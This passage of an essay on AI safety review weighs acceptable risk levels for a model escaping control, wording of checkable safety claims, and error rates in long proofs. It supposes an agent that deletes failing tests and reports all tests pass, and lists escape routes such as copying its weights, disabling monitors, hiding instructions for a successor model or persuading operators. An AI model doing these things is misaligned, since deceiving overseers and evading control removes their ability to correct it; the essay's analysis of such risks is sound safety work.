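This rate is once in 800 billion years, about 57 times the age of the universe, or roughly 1 in 10^12 a year. If reviewers approved one proposal a year and any false acceptance would kill everyone, they would need an error rate 800 million times lower than 1 in 1,000.

There are good reasons to doubt this figure. HSE based its criterion on the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. It warns that the criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not be valid for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. A disaster that kills everyone differs from an industrial accident much more than either of those does, and the calculation extends the criterion to 160 million times as many deaths.

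The result also depends heavily on the assumption of inverse proportion. Koessler and colleagues describe a Dutch nuclear limit that falls with the square of the number of deaths, so an accident ten times as deadly has to be 100 times as rare. For 8 billion deaths, that formula gives a limit of about 1.6 × 10^-23 a year, 80 billion times stricter than the figure from the UK criterion. Even for accidents that kill 1,000 people, the frequency regulators accept ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year across industries and countries.

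HSE does not enforce its societal criterion as strictly as the calculation might suggest. Its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers major chemical hazards, states that current policy is not to enforce risk reduction where the risk is purely societal. A reviewer who insisted on 1 in 10^12 would probably have to refuse every submission, because it is hard to imagine evidence that could support that figure. The criterion is still a reason to be stricter than the individual limits when one mistake could kill a very large number of people.

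### A target from expected loss

Economists would support another month of checking as long as the amount it reduces the probability of failure, multiplied by the loss a failure would cause, is greater than the loss from the delay.

Jones (2025) notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that US policymakers value a life at about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head. For comparison, Jones estimates that during the Covid-19 pandemic the United States gave up about 4% of its annual output to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

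Suppose that a submission starts with a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong, that each month of checking halves that chance, and that a wrong approval would kill everyone. Suppose each month of delay also costs $500 per person in lost benefits. These numbers are invented, except for the value of a life.

| Error rate before the month | Risk removed during the month | Value per person | Worth $500? |
|---|---|---|---|
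| 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 | $50,000 | Yes |
| 1 in 800 | 1 in 1,600 | $6,250 | Yes |
| 1 in 6,400 | 1 in 12,800 | $781 | Yes |
| 1 in 12,800 | 1 in 25,600 | $391 | No |

The reviewer should stop after seven months, with an error rate of 1 in 12,800. If delay cost $5,000 a month, the reviewer should stop after four months, with an error rate of 1 in 1,600. If only 1 wrong approval in 100 were fatal, and no other harm counted, even the first month of review would be worth only $500, the same as its cost.

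HSE would set a stricter standard, because it expects people to keep reducing a risk until the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If "grossly" means ten times, the reviewer in the original example should continue for three more months and stop at about 1 in 100,000. Counting future generations would also lower the target, because the loss would then include everyone who would never be born.

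An advantage of this method is that the reviewer must state how much harm delay would do and how much further checking would help. The halving in the example is optimistic, because real checking may find most of the detectable errors early. After that, another month would remove very little risk, even though a lot remained. By this calculation, the reviewer should then stop checking, but that would not mean the model was safe enough to approve.

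### The cost of turning down a sound model

When further checking is no longer useful, the reviewer has to approve or refuse. Approval is better if the chance that the claim is wrong, multiplied by the harm of a false acceptance, is less than the chance that it is right, multiplied by the harm of a false rejection. A reviewer who approves only when the chance of error is below 1 in 1,000 is therefore treating a false acceptance as 999 times as bad as a false rejection.

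With the figures above, a fatal false acceptance costs $10 million per person. A false rejection that delayed the benefits by 20 months would cost $10,000 per person, which would put the break-even point very close to 1 in 1,000. If the developer could fix the problem and resubmit in two months, the cost would fall to $1,000 per person and the break-even point to about 1 in 10,000. The reviewer can therefore be stricter when a rejected model is easier to replace.

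A rejection can also cause harm beyond delay. The model might have helped to cure diseases, or a less careful competitor might release something worse in the meantime. Developers have an obvious interest in making the argument about competitors. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies count the risk from competitors' expected systems as part of the background risk, each may behave recklessly because it expects the others to do so.

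### Targets proposed for AI

Koessler and colleagues argue that risk thresholds, meaning limits on the likelihood and severity of harm, should help determine which capabilities call for which safeguards, but they do not propose a number. They think thresholds should, for now, inform decisions to release a model but not settle them, because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable. There is little data from past incidents, and people do not understand well how the systems work or why they fail.

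A threshold also needs a stated scope. US regulators once limited the risk from each of three rocket-launch hazards to 30 in a million, and later replaced those limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. The total hardly changed, rising from 90 to 100 in a million. Escape is likewise only one way the model in the invented case could cause a disaster. If society would accept a combined risk of 1 in 1,000 from escape, misuse in biological weapons and misuse in cyberattacks, an equal split would leave about 1 in 3,000 for escape.

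The physicist Max Tegmark wants companies to calculate the "Compton constant", his term for the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. It is named after Arthur Compton, who said in 1959 that he had approved the first atomic bomb test after calculating the odds of a runaway fusion reaction as slightly less than one in three million, according to News Sniffer's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*. Tegmark puts the probability at 90% for a highly advanced AI, PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations* reports. He hopes that if several companies calculated the figure by an agreed method, the result would create political pressure for safety measures.

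Estimating the Compton constant does not settle what level is acceptable. If a reviewer adopted Compton's one in three million as a limit, it would be 3,000 times stricter than the target in the invented case. The comparison is imperfect because physicists could use known physical laws and measurements to calculate whether a fusion reaction would spread, whereas nobody has an equally well-tested theory of when an AI system will try to escape. Two companies could follow the same method and get very different answers because they started with different assumptions.

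In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) lists the computer scientist Stuart Russell among those who express the same concern by comparing AI development to Russian roulette. With one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, the chance of death is about 17%, or 167 times the reviewer's limit. Bostrom thinks the comparison is misplaced because holding back from advanced AI is also risky, as people would go on dying of disease and old age.

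### The case for accepting more risk

Bostrom compares superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing disease and reversing ageing. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, which is what they could expect if everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone immediately, launching increases life expectancy when:

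(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence extended the remaining 40 years only to 60, the limit would be 33%.

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Charles Jones finds that how much risk faster economic growth could justify depends mainly on how much people gain from becoming richer. In one version of his model, each doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being. If AI raised growth to 10% a year and carried a 1% annual risk of extinction, the best policy in this version would be to use it for 40 years. Incomes would rise 55-fold, but there would be a 1 in 3 chance of human extinction. If the annual risk were 2%, it would be best not to use the AI at all.

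Jones also considers versions in which well-being has a ceiling. In one, an average American today has a well-being of 6 out of a maximum of 7. Infinite wealth could then add only one point, so a gamble between 7 and death, which counts as 0, is worth taking only if the risk of death is below 1 in 7. Ordinary growth would bring part of the gain anyway, which halves the acceptable risk to about 7%. For 10% growth instead of infinite wealth, the acceptable risk is 4.9%, and with a lower ceiling it is 1.9%.

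If AI also halved the death rate, the last two limits would rise to 29% and 26.5%. Extra years of life are worth far more in this model than extra wealth, because wealth adds less and less as people get richer. The acceptable risk also depends on how much people discount the future. If they hardly discounted it, almost no risk of extinction would be acceptable if AI only made them richer, but Jones's model could justify a risk of more than 90% if AI also lengthened their lives.

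All these limits are far above 1 in 1,000, but most of them come from comparing launching now with never launching, while the reviewer can also ask for more checking. A patient who would accept surgery with a 30% risk of death should still wait a week if a test could reduce the risk to 5%. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay AI until the risk can fall no further, and that calculations like his apply after that point. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024) extends the model to include pauses. A 2025 update reports that the original code contained an error, and that pauses are worthwhile in some cases when the error is corrected.

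Bostrom includes waiting in his later models, where the recommended delays are usually short. For example, if safety research halves the risk every year, the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give a best delay of 2.6 years for an initial risk of 20% and about seven months for an initial risk of 5%. In both cases the risk at launch is about 3.4%. By then, another year of waiting would save fewer people from an AI disaster than would die of other causes. For waiting to remain worthwhile until the risk fell to 1 in 1,000, safety research would have to halve the risk about every ten days.

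This is a serious challenge to a strict target, but it rests on large assumptions. The benefits in the model come from a superintelligence that cures ageing, while a reviewer will usually be judging a system that does much less. Delaying that lesser system by six months loses six months of its own benefits, unless the delay also postpones superintelligence. The result also depends on how people value the future. With a 50% risk that safety research cannot reduce, the best choice in Bostrom's model changes from launching as soon as possible to never launching when he discounts future years of life at 3% a year.

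Bostrom also counts only the interests of people alive today. He leaves future generations for later work and says that other factors would matter to an overall judgement. One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objects that even people alive today want things that a sum of life-years doesn't include, such as happy lives for their children or a world that does not end. Someone replying agrees that concern for children favours waiting, but adds that people may also want their parents to live, which favours speed. Jones similarly concedes that his own model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, while many people think extinction is worse.

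### Who may accept the risk

Patients who choose surgery are risking their own lives. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's position abhorrent in present circumstances. His *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025) uses a different example, in which a taxi driver offers to jump a rising bridge. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing the passenger and two close relatives. The passenger would obviously refuse, but a developer who releases a dangerous model exposes billions of people who have no chance to refuse.

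If asked, they would not all give the same answer. Jones's model implies that poor people would accept more risk than rich people, because extra income benefits them more. Someone who is old or seriously ill might accept a risk that a healthy 20-year-old would not. Developers' answers may differ too. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that humanity as a whole could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, but that selfish actors who care about their own survival should accept even more. If so, a developer's willingness to share the risk does not show that it is acceptable to everyone else.

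Regulators deal with this partly by setting stricter limits for people who did not choose the risk. HSE's limit for the public is ten times stricter than its limit for workers. HSE also consults the people affected, whose views do not always match the estimated risk. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in 1993, respondents to a public consultation supported licensing for adventure activities, although the historic risk of death was low according to the consultation paper. People expected a very high standard of care from organisations responsible for the young.

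Bostrom's critics and defenders disagree about whether his calculation could guide a public decision. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic says that society obviously should not base its choices on a view that counts only existing people. The reply is that governments usually take an even narrower view, since they give little weight to people in future millennia and relatively little to people in other countries. That may describe governments accurately, but it does not give any one of them the right to accept a risk for the whole world.

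Koessler and colleagues think regulators should ideally set the thresholds, because they have more legitimacy than companies and better incentives when the harm would fall on others. They also think the threshold should be set before anyone estimates the risk, since a company that already has an estimate has a strong incentive to decide that the risk is acceptable. Companies would then be tempted to produce an estimate just below the threshold, so they suggest that regulators verify companies' estimates or require outside assessors. In the invented case, the developer should therefore have no say in the 1 in 1,000 target, and the reviewer should not relax it after seeing the submission.

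## Stating the claim when it depends on human values

The reviewer's target of 1 in 1,000 limits the chance that the claim is wrong, so somebody first has to write down exactly what would make it wrong. People make mistakes here even with simple programs. Suppose the specification for a sorting program is that its output must be a list in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and a computer could verify a proof that it does, but the program is useless for sorting. Whoever wrote the specification forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

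A reviewer should look for this kind of error first, because every later check uses the claim as its standard. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that the model satisfies the claim as written and is still dangerous in the way people feared. Even a flawless proof of the claim would not reduce that chance, which is already ten times the reviewer's target. Checking the wording is also quick, since a claim may fit on one page while the argument for it runs to 1,000 steps.

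Many safety faults in other engineered systems began at this stage, in the specification. HSE's *Out of Control* examined 34 incidents involving industrial control systems and traced the primary cause of 15 (44%) to the specification and five to design and implementation. *Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical, Embedded Systems* (Lutz, 1993) studied 387 errors that engineers found while testing software for the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The safety-related errors came most often from gaps between the written requirements and what the system needed, or from misunderstandings about how the software connected to the rest of the spacecraft. The HSE sample is small, and neither study involved AI. But the engineers agreed on what their equipment was for, while people discussing alignment often disagree about what the AI is for.

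### From "aligned" to a claim someone can check

The claim "the system is aligned" does not specify whose intentions count. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that the useful question is whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost. A system can perform almost perfectly and be open to inspection, yet serve one group at the expense of another. For example, a shop's AI assistant that steered customers towards expensive products because the shop told it to would be aligned with the shop's intentions but not with the customers'.

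Even for one person there are several possible targets, and an assistant can satisfy any one of them and fail the others. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values. Suppose someone tells an assistant to book the cheapest flight to a wedding. The cheapest flight may land after the ceremony, so following the instruction would defeat the person's intention. Their past choices may reveal a preference for flying, even though they would take the train if they were better informed. If they are ill, it may be in their interest to stay at home.

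The claim also needs a limit on the situations it covers, because some depend on facts that nobody knows yet. Großmann gives the example of an AI system that helps a pharmaceutical company optimise a protein interaction. This help may be harmless today but could have a harmful use if a new pathogen turns out to use a closely related interaction. A claim that the model gives no dangerous biological help would then be false because of a discovery made after the reviewer approved it. A claim about pathogens on a dated list would avoid this problem but cover less.

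Without an end date, the claim also covers future versions of the model, tools not yet connected to it, and standards of conduct not yet adopted.

Finally, someone has to choose what to measure. Economists who study delegation call an outcome "non-verifiable" when both parties can see what happened but cannot prove it to an outsider such as a court. A claim about a model's aims is even harder to verify, because nobody can observe the aims directly. Recorded actions are easier to check, but a measure based on them can still fail to capture what people value. If the developer counts user complaints, for example, a model can improve its score by talking people out of complaining.

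### The argument that no unique target exists

Großmann argues that human values do not define one fixed target, for three reasons. The first is the normative problem of deciding what the target should be when people's values conflict. The second is the epistemic problem of finding out what people want and what an action will lead to. The third is that behaviour is incomplete evidence of either, since someone who buys cigarettes every day may badly want to stop smoking.

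The third problem is that the target changes over time, and AI systems may help change it. Großmann calls this performative target shift, and suggests that people who deal with AI systems all day may gradually become more willing to let them act on their own. In the invented case, operators who get used to granting the model's requests might authorise things after a year that they would have refused at the start, and the model would still be aligned by their new standard.

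This argument is strong against any submission that claims alignment with "human values" without specifying them, but much weaker against one that states its target and the date on which that target was fixed. Großmann himself accepts that narrow, well-specified objectives can be achieved under restricted conditions. The question of who should choose the objective remains open.

### Choosing the target by a fair procedure

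One reply is that people who disagree about values can still agree on how to choose principles. In *A Matter of Principle*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) propose aligning AI with principles that come out of a fair process. They reject "human intentions" and "helpful, honest and harmless" as targets because they think neither gives a system enough guidance when its actions affect several parties, and both ignore the need to justify a system's conduct to everyone it affects. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) compares the process to democratic deliberation, but notes that current practice is some way from this, because the principles developers use in training often come from private decisions and a mixture of policy guidelines, legal protocols and human rights documents.

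Großmann finds this more plausible than assuming a single correct value system, but objects that people would then have to define a fair process. A well-known voting puzzle shows why that is difficult. Suppose three groups of equal size must decide what an assistant should do when it learns that its user is planning something harmful.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
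| Group 1 | Comply | Refuse | Report the user |
| Group 2 | Refuse | Report the user | Comply |
| Group 3 | Report the user | Comply | Refuse |

Two groups out of three prefer complying to refusing, two prefer refusing to reporting, and two prefer reporting to complying. If they first vote between complying and refusing, and then between the winner and reporting, they choose to report the user. If they start with refusing against reporting, they choose to comply. Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore decide the outcome, even though every vote is fair.

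Other researchers doubt the current methods. In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov examine crowdsourcing, RLHF and constitutional AI. They conclude that where people reasonably disagree about morals, none of the three gives enough reason to think a controversial output is right, or enough political legitimacy to impose it. CERTAIN, a European research centre, describes another paper in *New AISoLA contribution on Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*. That paper finds democratic procedures harder to defend than people commonly assume, and recommends combining public participation with expert judgement and institutional safeguards.

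A fair procedure would still help the reviewer, because it would produce a written target that the developer did not choose alone, and the reviewer could check whether it took place as described. But the reviewer could not check in the same way whether the result was right.

### Whether narrow claims avoid disputed values

A developer can avoid most of these disputes by claiming less. The claim "The model does not deceive its operators" does not involve abortion, taxation or what makes a good life, so people with very different values could all want it to be true.

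But someone still has to define "deceive". Suppose an agent asked to repair a program deletes three tests that keep failing, then reports that all tests pass. The report is literally true, so a definition that covers only false statements would exclude it. A definition that covers anything that leaves the operator with a false belief would include it, but would also include an honest summary that a hurried operator misread. A definition in between might cover leaving out what the operator needed to know, and people would have to judge what that is. Großmann describes a similar choice in research on bias. Researchers removed the association between "receptionist" and "female" from a system's representation of words but kept the one between "queen" and "female". They had to judge which was a harmful stereotype and which was part of the word's meaning.

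A narrow claim also favours some people over others. If the operators tell the model to hide a product defect from the public and it obeys, the claims that it stays under their control and does not deceive them would both be true, but the public would be worse off. Anyone who approves a model because of these claims is assuming that the operators will use it acceptably, and people who distrust the operators have no reason to share that assumption.

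Narrow claims therefore still involve value judgements, but fewer of them, and they are easier to see. People who disagree about almost everything can usually agree on whether a model copied a file to a forbidden machine. A reviewer can also measure this agreement by having two people read the definition and separately classify the same 10,000 test episodes. If they disagree about 50, the developer's report of "no failures" depends partly on who did the classifying, and the definition needs more work.

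### A valid formal proof and a different written one

After people agree on a claim in ordinary language, someone may have to translate it into a formal language so that a computer can check it. A recent case from mathematics shows how this translation can go wrong, even in a field with no dispute about values.

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. The AI's proof is meant to show that the problem's equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believe the 166-page manuscript is technically correct but have so far struggled to learn anything from it. OpenAI also published a version written in the proof assistant Lean.

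Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, compared the written and Lean versions and found mismatches, including one in a lemma, an intermediate result used to prove the main theorem. The lemma involves a known function F, defined on a square whose opposite edges are joined, and an unknown function φ whose rate of change in one fixed direction equals F everywhere. It limits how large φ can be, based on the derivatives of F. The first derivative measures how fast F changes, the second how fast the first derivative changes, and so on. In the simplest case, the written lemma uses F and its first four derivatives, while the closest theorem in the Lean code uses the first five. To limit the first m derivatives of φ as well, the written lemma uses m + 4 derivatives of F and the Lean theorem uses m + 5.

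The extra derivative makes the Lean result weaker. Suppose F is a ripple with 1,000 waves across the square, scaled so that its fourth derivative peaks at 1. Its fifth derivative then peaks at about 6,283. The written lemma bounds φ by a constant times 1, while the Lean theorem bounds it only by another constant times 6,283. The Lean bound grows with the number of waves, while the written bound doesn't change.

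The mismatch arose because the two proofs add up an infinite series in different ways. Both split F into waves and need the contributions of the shorter waves to shrink quickly enough for the total to be finite. The paper's proof needs them to shrink only with the cube of the frequency. The code reuses a general result in which they shrink with the fourth power, which requires one more derivative.

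Another mismatch occurs in a step towards showing that two solutions of the same flow problem have the same velocity. The paper bounds a pressure term using only the local size of the difference between the two velocities. The code uses a different argument, and its bound also depends on how steeply that difference changes.

Neither mismatch shows that the theorem is false. The weaker estimates were good enough for the code's own proof, which the computer accepted. Hansen thinks the code reflects a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. Bastounis and colleagues do not say whether the written proof is correct. They conclude that the Lean code does not verify it, so mathematicians still have to review it like any other proof.

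A much smaller example shows how a false written proof can be turned into a valid formal one. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. When they asked the model to write this argument in Lean, it returned a valid proof with the correct factorisation, (x + 1)(x − 1)². A procedure that revises a translation until Lean accepts it will tend to do this, because Lean checks whether the new proof is valid, not whether it follows the old one.

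The reviewer in the invented case has more reason to care about the written proof than the judge of a mathematical prize, for whom the final theorem may be all that counts. The developer's theorem is about a mathematical model, and the written argument has to connect it to the real system. If step 400 of the argument relies on a limit that appears in the written proof but not in the code, the machine check does not support that step. The reviewer should therefore match every result the argument uses to a particular statement in the code.

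Sometimes the dispute is about the main theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI claimed to have proved the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, a framework that underlies particle physics, and described this as part of another of the seven prize problems. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a critical blog post, argues that the official problem description expressly excludes the weak kind of existence OpenAI claims to have proved, unless the solver also establishes further properties. If the critic is right, a correct proof would still not settle that part of the problem.

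### How hard it is to translate faithfully

Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reports that the team needed two weeks of detailed work to find the Navier–Stokes mismatch, which OpenAI has since confirmed. GPT-6 Astra identified the extra derivative in under four minutes, but Bastounis and colleagues had told it which lemma to examine. AI systems have done worse at checking translations more generally. In spring 2026 Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean. One Lean user examined a book in which Meta claimed to have formalised 56% of the statements, and could not find any formalised statement without a fatal error. Meta had relied mainly on other AI systems to check whether the translations were faithful.

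Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can always tell whether a faithful translation exists. Their example is a textbook that gives an equation in n and at least nine other unknowns, all non-negative whole numbers. The textbook defines N as the smallest n for which the equation has no solution. It then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. If N exists, the statement is elementary algebra. If the equation has a solution for every n, then N and r do not exist, and a faithful translator should refuse to translate the statement. No algorithm can decide for every such equation whether N exists, even with a device that solves the halting problem. The difficulty rises without limit as the definitions become more elaborate.

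This result assumes a translator that must handle an unlimited family of texts, never make a mistake, and always either give a faithful translation or report that none is possible. The proof does not rule out a translator that sometimes answers "I don't know", or a person who carefully checks one claim. It also does not explain the Navier–Stokes mismatches, which are ordinary differences that people can see by comparing the two formulas.

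The example does show a trap that reviewers can look for. Take the simpler equation x + y = n. It has a solution for every n (x = n, y = 0), so N does not exist. But Lean's standard function for finding the smallest number in a set returns 0 when the set is empty. A careless translation therefore makes N equal to 0 and r equal to 1, and Lean accepts the remark. A safety claim can fail in the same way. Suppose a developer proves that the highest risk score in the model's activity log stays below a limit, and the software gives an empty log a highest score of 0. If the logging system breaks down and records nothing, the claim still holds even though nobody is monitoring the model.

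### A checkable version of the invented claim

The developer in the invented case claimed that the model will not act to escape and that its operators will therefore keep control of it. A checkable version of this claim might read as follows.

For 12 months after release, this version of the model, running with the approved tools, will not do any of the following unless a named operator has authorised it in writing:

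- copy its parameters, or start another copy of itself, outside the approved machines
- obtain or use a password or access key that no operator gave it
- change or disable its logs, its monitors or its own permissions
- start any new action more than ten seconds after an operator orders it to stop.

An attempt counts even if something blocks it, and any period without a complete log counts as a failure. Two people who do not work for the developer classify the recorded actions separately, and a third resolves any disagreements.

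Before accepting this wording, the reviewer should look for two kinds of counterexample. The claim is too weak if the model could keep every rule and the operators would still lose control. It will cause false rejections if the model could break a rule without anyone minding, for example by using an access key that an operator clearly meant to provide but sent to the wrong folder. The rewritten claim still leaves out a lot.

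| What the rewriting leaves out | Example |
|---|---|
| The model's aims | It intends to escape but waits longer than 12 months for a good opportunity |
| Other routes to escape | It hides instructions in its output that influence the training of its successor |
| Persuasion | It talks an operator into authorising a copy on an outside machine |
| Later changes | The developer retrains the model or connects a new tool |
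| The operators' own ability to keep control | They can halt the model but cannot reverse what it has already done |
| Harm under the operators' control | They order it to do something that injures other people |
| Many systems together | Each copy keeps the rules, but their combined activity is too much for people to audit |

Omitting persuasion is especially awkward because a persuasive model can get around the rule about authorisation by talking people into granting it wider permissions. The developer could add that the model may never ask for them, but reviewers would then have to decide when a truthful report, such as "I cannot finish this task without access to the other server", counts as asking.

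## Checking a long argument by hand

Once the reviewer accepts the wording of the claim, they read the argument for it. In the invented case, the argument has 1,000 steps, and the conclusion follows only if every step is right. Even a very careful author will almost certainly make a mistake somewhere in an argument that long.

### How error grows with length

Let n be the number of steps and e the probability that the author gets any one of them wrong. Each step is right with probability 1 − e. If errors in different steps are independent, the chance that the whole argument contains no error is:

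(1 − e)^n

Suppose the author makes an error in 0.5% of steps. Over 1,000 steps, the chance of no error is 0.995^1000, or about 0.7%, and the argument contains five errors on average. An author who made errors in only 0.1% of steps would have a 37% chance of making none. To have a 99.9% chance of making none, the author would need an error rate of about one step in a million.

Real errors are not fully independent. An author who misunderstands a term may get several steps wrong for the same reason, so errors come in clusters and more arguments have none. If errors always came in clusters of five, the invented argument would contain one cluster on average, and its chance of having no errors would rise from 0.7% to about 37%.

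Suppose that two reviewers check every step, that each finds 70% of the errors, and that the author corrects whatever they find without making new mistakes. If the reviewers' misses are independent, an error has a 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% chance of getting past both. An average of 0.45 errors would then remain, with a 64% chance that none do. Reducing the chance of a remaining error to below 1 in 1,000 would take eight such reviewers.

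Adding reviewers helps much less when they miss the same errors. Suppose one error in five is invisible to everyone, perhaps because it relies on a result the whole field wrongly believes. Each reviewer can still find 70% of all errors by finding 87.5% of the visible ones, so testing reviewers one at a time would not reveal the problem.

| Review of the 1,000 steps | Average errors left | Chance of none |
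|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 5 | 0.7% |
| One reviewer | 1.5 | 22% |
| Two reviewers, independent | 0.45 | 64% |
| Two reviewers, one error in five invisible to both | 1.06 | 35% |
| Ten reviewers, one error in five invisible to all | 1.00 | 37% |
| Two reviewers who miss exactly the same errors | 1.5 | 22% |

### Errors that can be repaired

Many errors do little damage, such as a wrong constant in a bound that had room to spare, or a missing case that needs only one more paragraph. Some serious errors can also be repaired. After Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, a reviewer found a significant flaw, which took Wiles about another year to fix, as Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* recounts. Other errors leave the author with no way to reach the conclusion.

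If one error in ten in the invented argument is of this fatal kind, two independent reviewers leave a 4.4% chance that a fatal error remains, which is still 44 times the reviewer's target. The argument would meet the target only if at most about one error in 450 were fatal.

A fatal error means the argument no longer gives the reviewer a reason to believe the claim, but the claim may still be true, because the model may stay under control for reasons the developer never thought of. The figures above are therefore probabilities that the argument fails, and the probability that the claim is false will usually be lower.

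### How often people make errors, and how often they find them

The rates of 0.5% and 70% are assumptions, but researchers have measured similar quantities in several kinds of work. Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* (1983) estimates that a nuclear power plant operator following a written procedure of more than ten items omits a given item about 3 times in 1,000 with boxes to tick, and about 10 times in 1,000 without them. Swain and Guttmann had little data for many tasks and relied heavily on expert judgement.

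A spreadsheet is more like an argument, since each formula uses the results of earlier ones. *What We Know About Spreadsheet Errors*, by Raymond Panko, pooled audits of 113 working spreadsheets and reported errors in 88% of them. *Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (Powell, Baker and Lawson, 2009) audited 50 more and found that between about 1% and 2% of the formulas were wrong, depending on what counted as an error. An author who gets 0.5% of steps wrong is fairly good by that standard.

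Detection rates vary much more. Swain and Guttmann estimate that someone who routinely checks another person's work against written materials misses about one error in ten. According to Steve McConnell's *Code Complete* (2004), formal software inspections, where several people prepare separately and then meet, typically find 60% of defects, while informal reviews find 25%.

Detection is easier to measure when the experimenter knows where the errors are. For a 1998 study in *JAMA*, Fiona Godlee and two colleagues at the *BMJ*, another medical journal, took a paper the *BMJ* had already accepted and inserted eight weaknesses in its design, analysis or interpretation. They sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who returned a report mentioned two of the eight weaknesses on average. Neither hiding the authors' names from reviewers nor asking reviewers to sign their reports made a significant difference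 to this number.

In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (2008), Sara Schroter and colleagues sent 607 *BMJ* reviewers three papers, each with nine major errors. Reviewers found an average of 2.6 in the first paper, 2.7 in the second and 3.0 in the third, and short training courses had only a small effect. These figures probably understate how many errors the reviewers could find, because journal reviewers usually spend only a few hours on a paper and have little incentive to list more errors once they have two good reasons to reject it.

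The table applies some of these rates to the invented argument with its five errors.

| Basis for the detection rate | Share of errors found | Chance that two independent checks leave no error |
|---|---|---|
| Routine checks in nuclear plants (Swain and Guttmann) | 90% | 95% |
| Formal code inspection (McConnell) | 60% | 45% |
| *BMJ* reviewers, first paper (Schroter and colleagues) | 29% | 8% |

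The last column still assumes independence, and Panko tested something close to that assumption in *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (1999). Students looked for eight planted errors in a spreadsheet. They found 63% when working alone and 83% in groups of three. If three people each found 63% independently, together they would find 95%. The groups therefore missed more than three times as many errors as expected under independence. One likely reason is that some errors are hard for everyone to find.

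Checks can also lose their independence because of how people carry them out. Johanna Westbrook and colleagues (2021) watched nurses at an Australian children's hospital give 5,140 doses of medicine. Hospital rules required a second nurse to check many of the doses, but only about 1% of those checks were independent. In nearly all the others, the first nurse gave the second an answer to confirm. For drugs that required a double-check, the researchers found no significant link between double-checking and fewer errors. Errors were less common when nurses chose to double-check a drug that did not require it, possibly because those nurses were paying more attention.

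### Mathematics as the best case

Errors get past review by hand even in mathematics, which should suit it better than almost any other subject. The terms have exact definitions, a step either follows or does not, and referees can take years if they need to. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport wrote in *How to Write a Proof* (1995) that, according to anecdotal evidence, as many as a third of published mathematics papers contain incorrect theorems or proofs. Nobody has measured the share properly, and most papers get far less attention than the famous results.

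The Kepler conjecture holds that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof that combined hundreds of pages of reasoning with extensive computer calculations. The *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, assigned a panel of 12 referees to check it. After years of work they could not certify the proof as a whole, according to The Indian Express, which draws on Kevin Hartnett's book *The Proof in the Code*. The head of the panel said they were 99% certain that it was correct. An editor wrote to Hales that the referees had "run out of energy to devote to the problem".

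The journal published the proof anyway, and Hales set out to have a computer check it. But if the reviewer in the invented case relied on a verdict like the referees', the remaining 1% of doubt would be ten times the target. The referees were experts who had already spent years on the proof, so the reviewer could not expect a little more time to remove the doubt.

OpenAI's claimed proof that Yang–Mills theory exists is 1,147 pages long. The company has kept it private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. Hindustan Times reports that the committee wants to be convinced the proof is correct before releasing it.

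Referees have also accepted proofs that were wrong. In 1991 Mikhail Kapranov and Vladimir Voevodsky, who later won the Fields Medal, published a theorem about using certain algebraic structures to describe shapes. Seven years later Carlos Simpson argued that the theorem could not be true, but he could not identify a faulty step in their proof, so mathematicians did not know which of the two arguments was wrong. The theorem was in fact false, but Voevodsky recalled in *The Origins and Motivations of Univalent Foundations* (2014) that he was sure he and Kapranov were right until the autumn of 2013.

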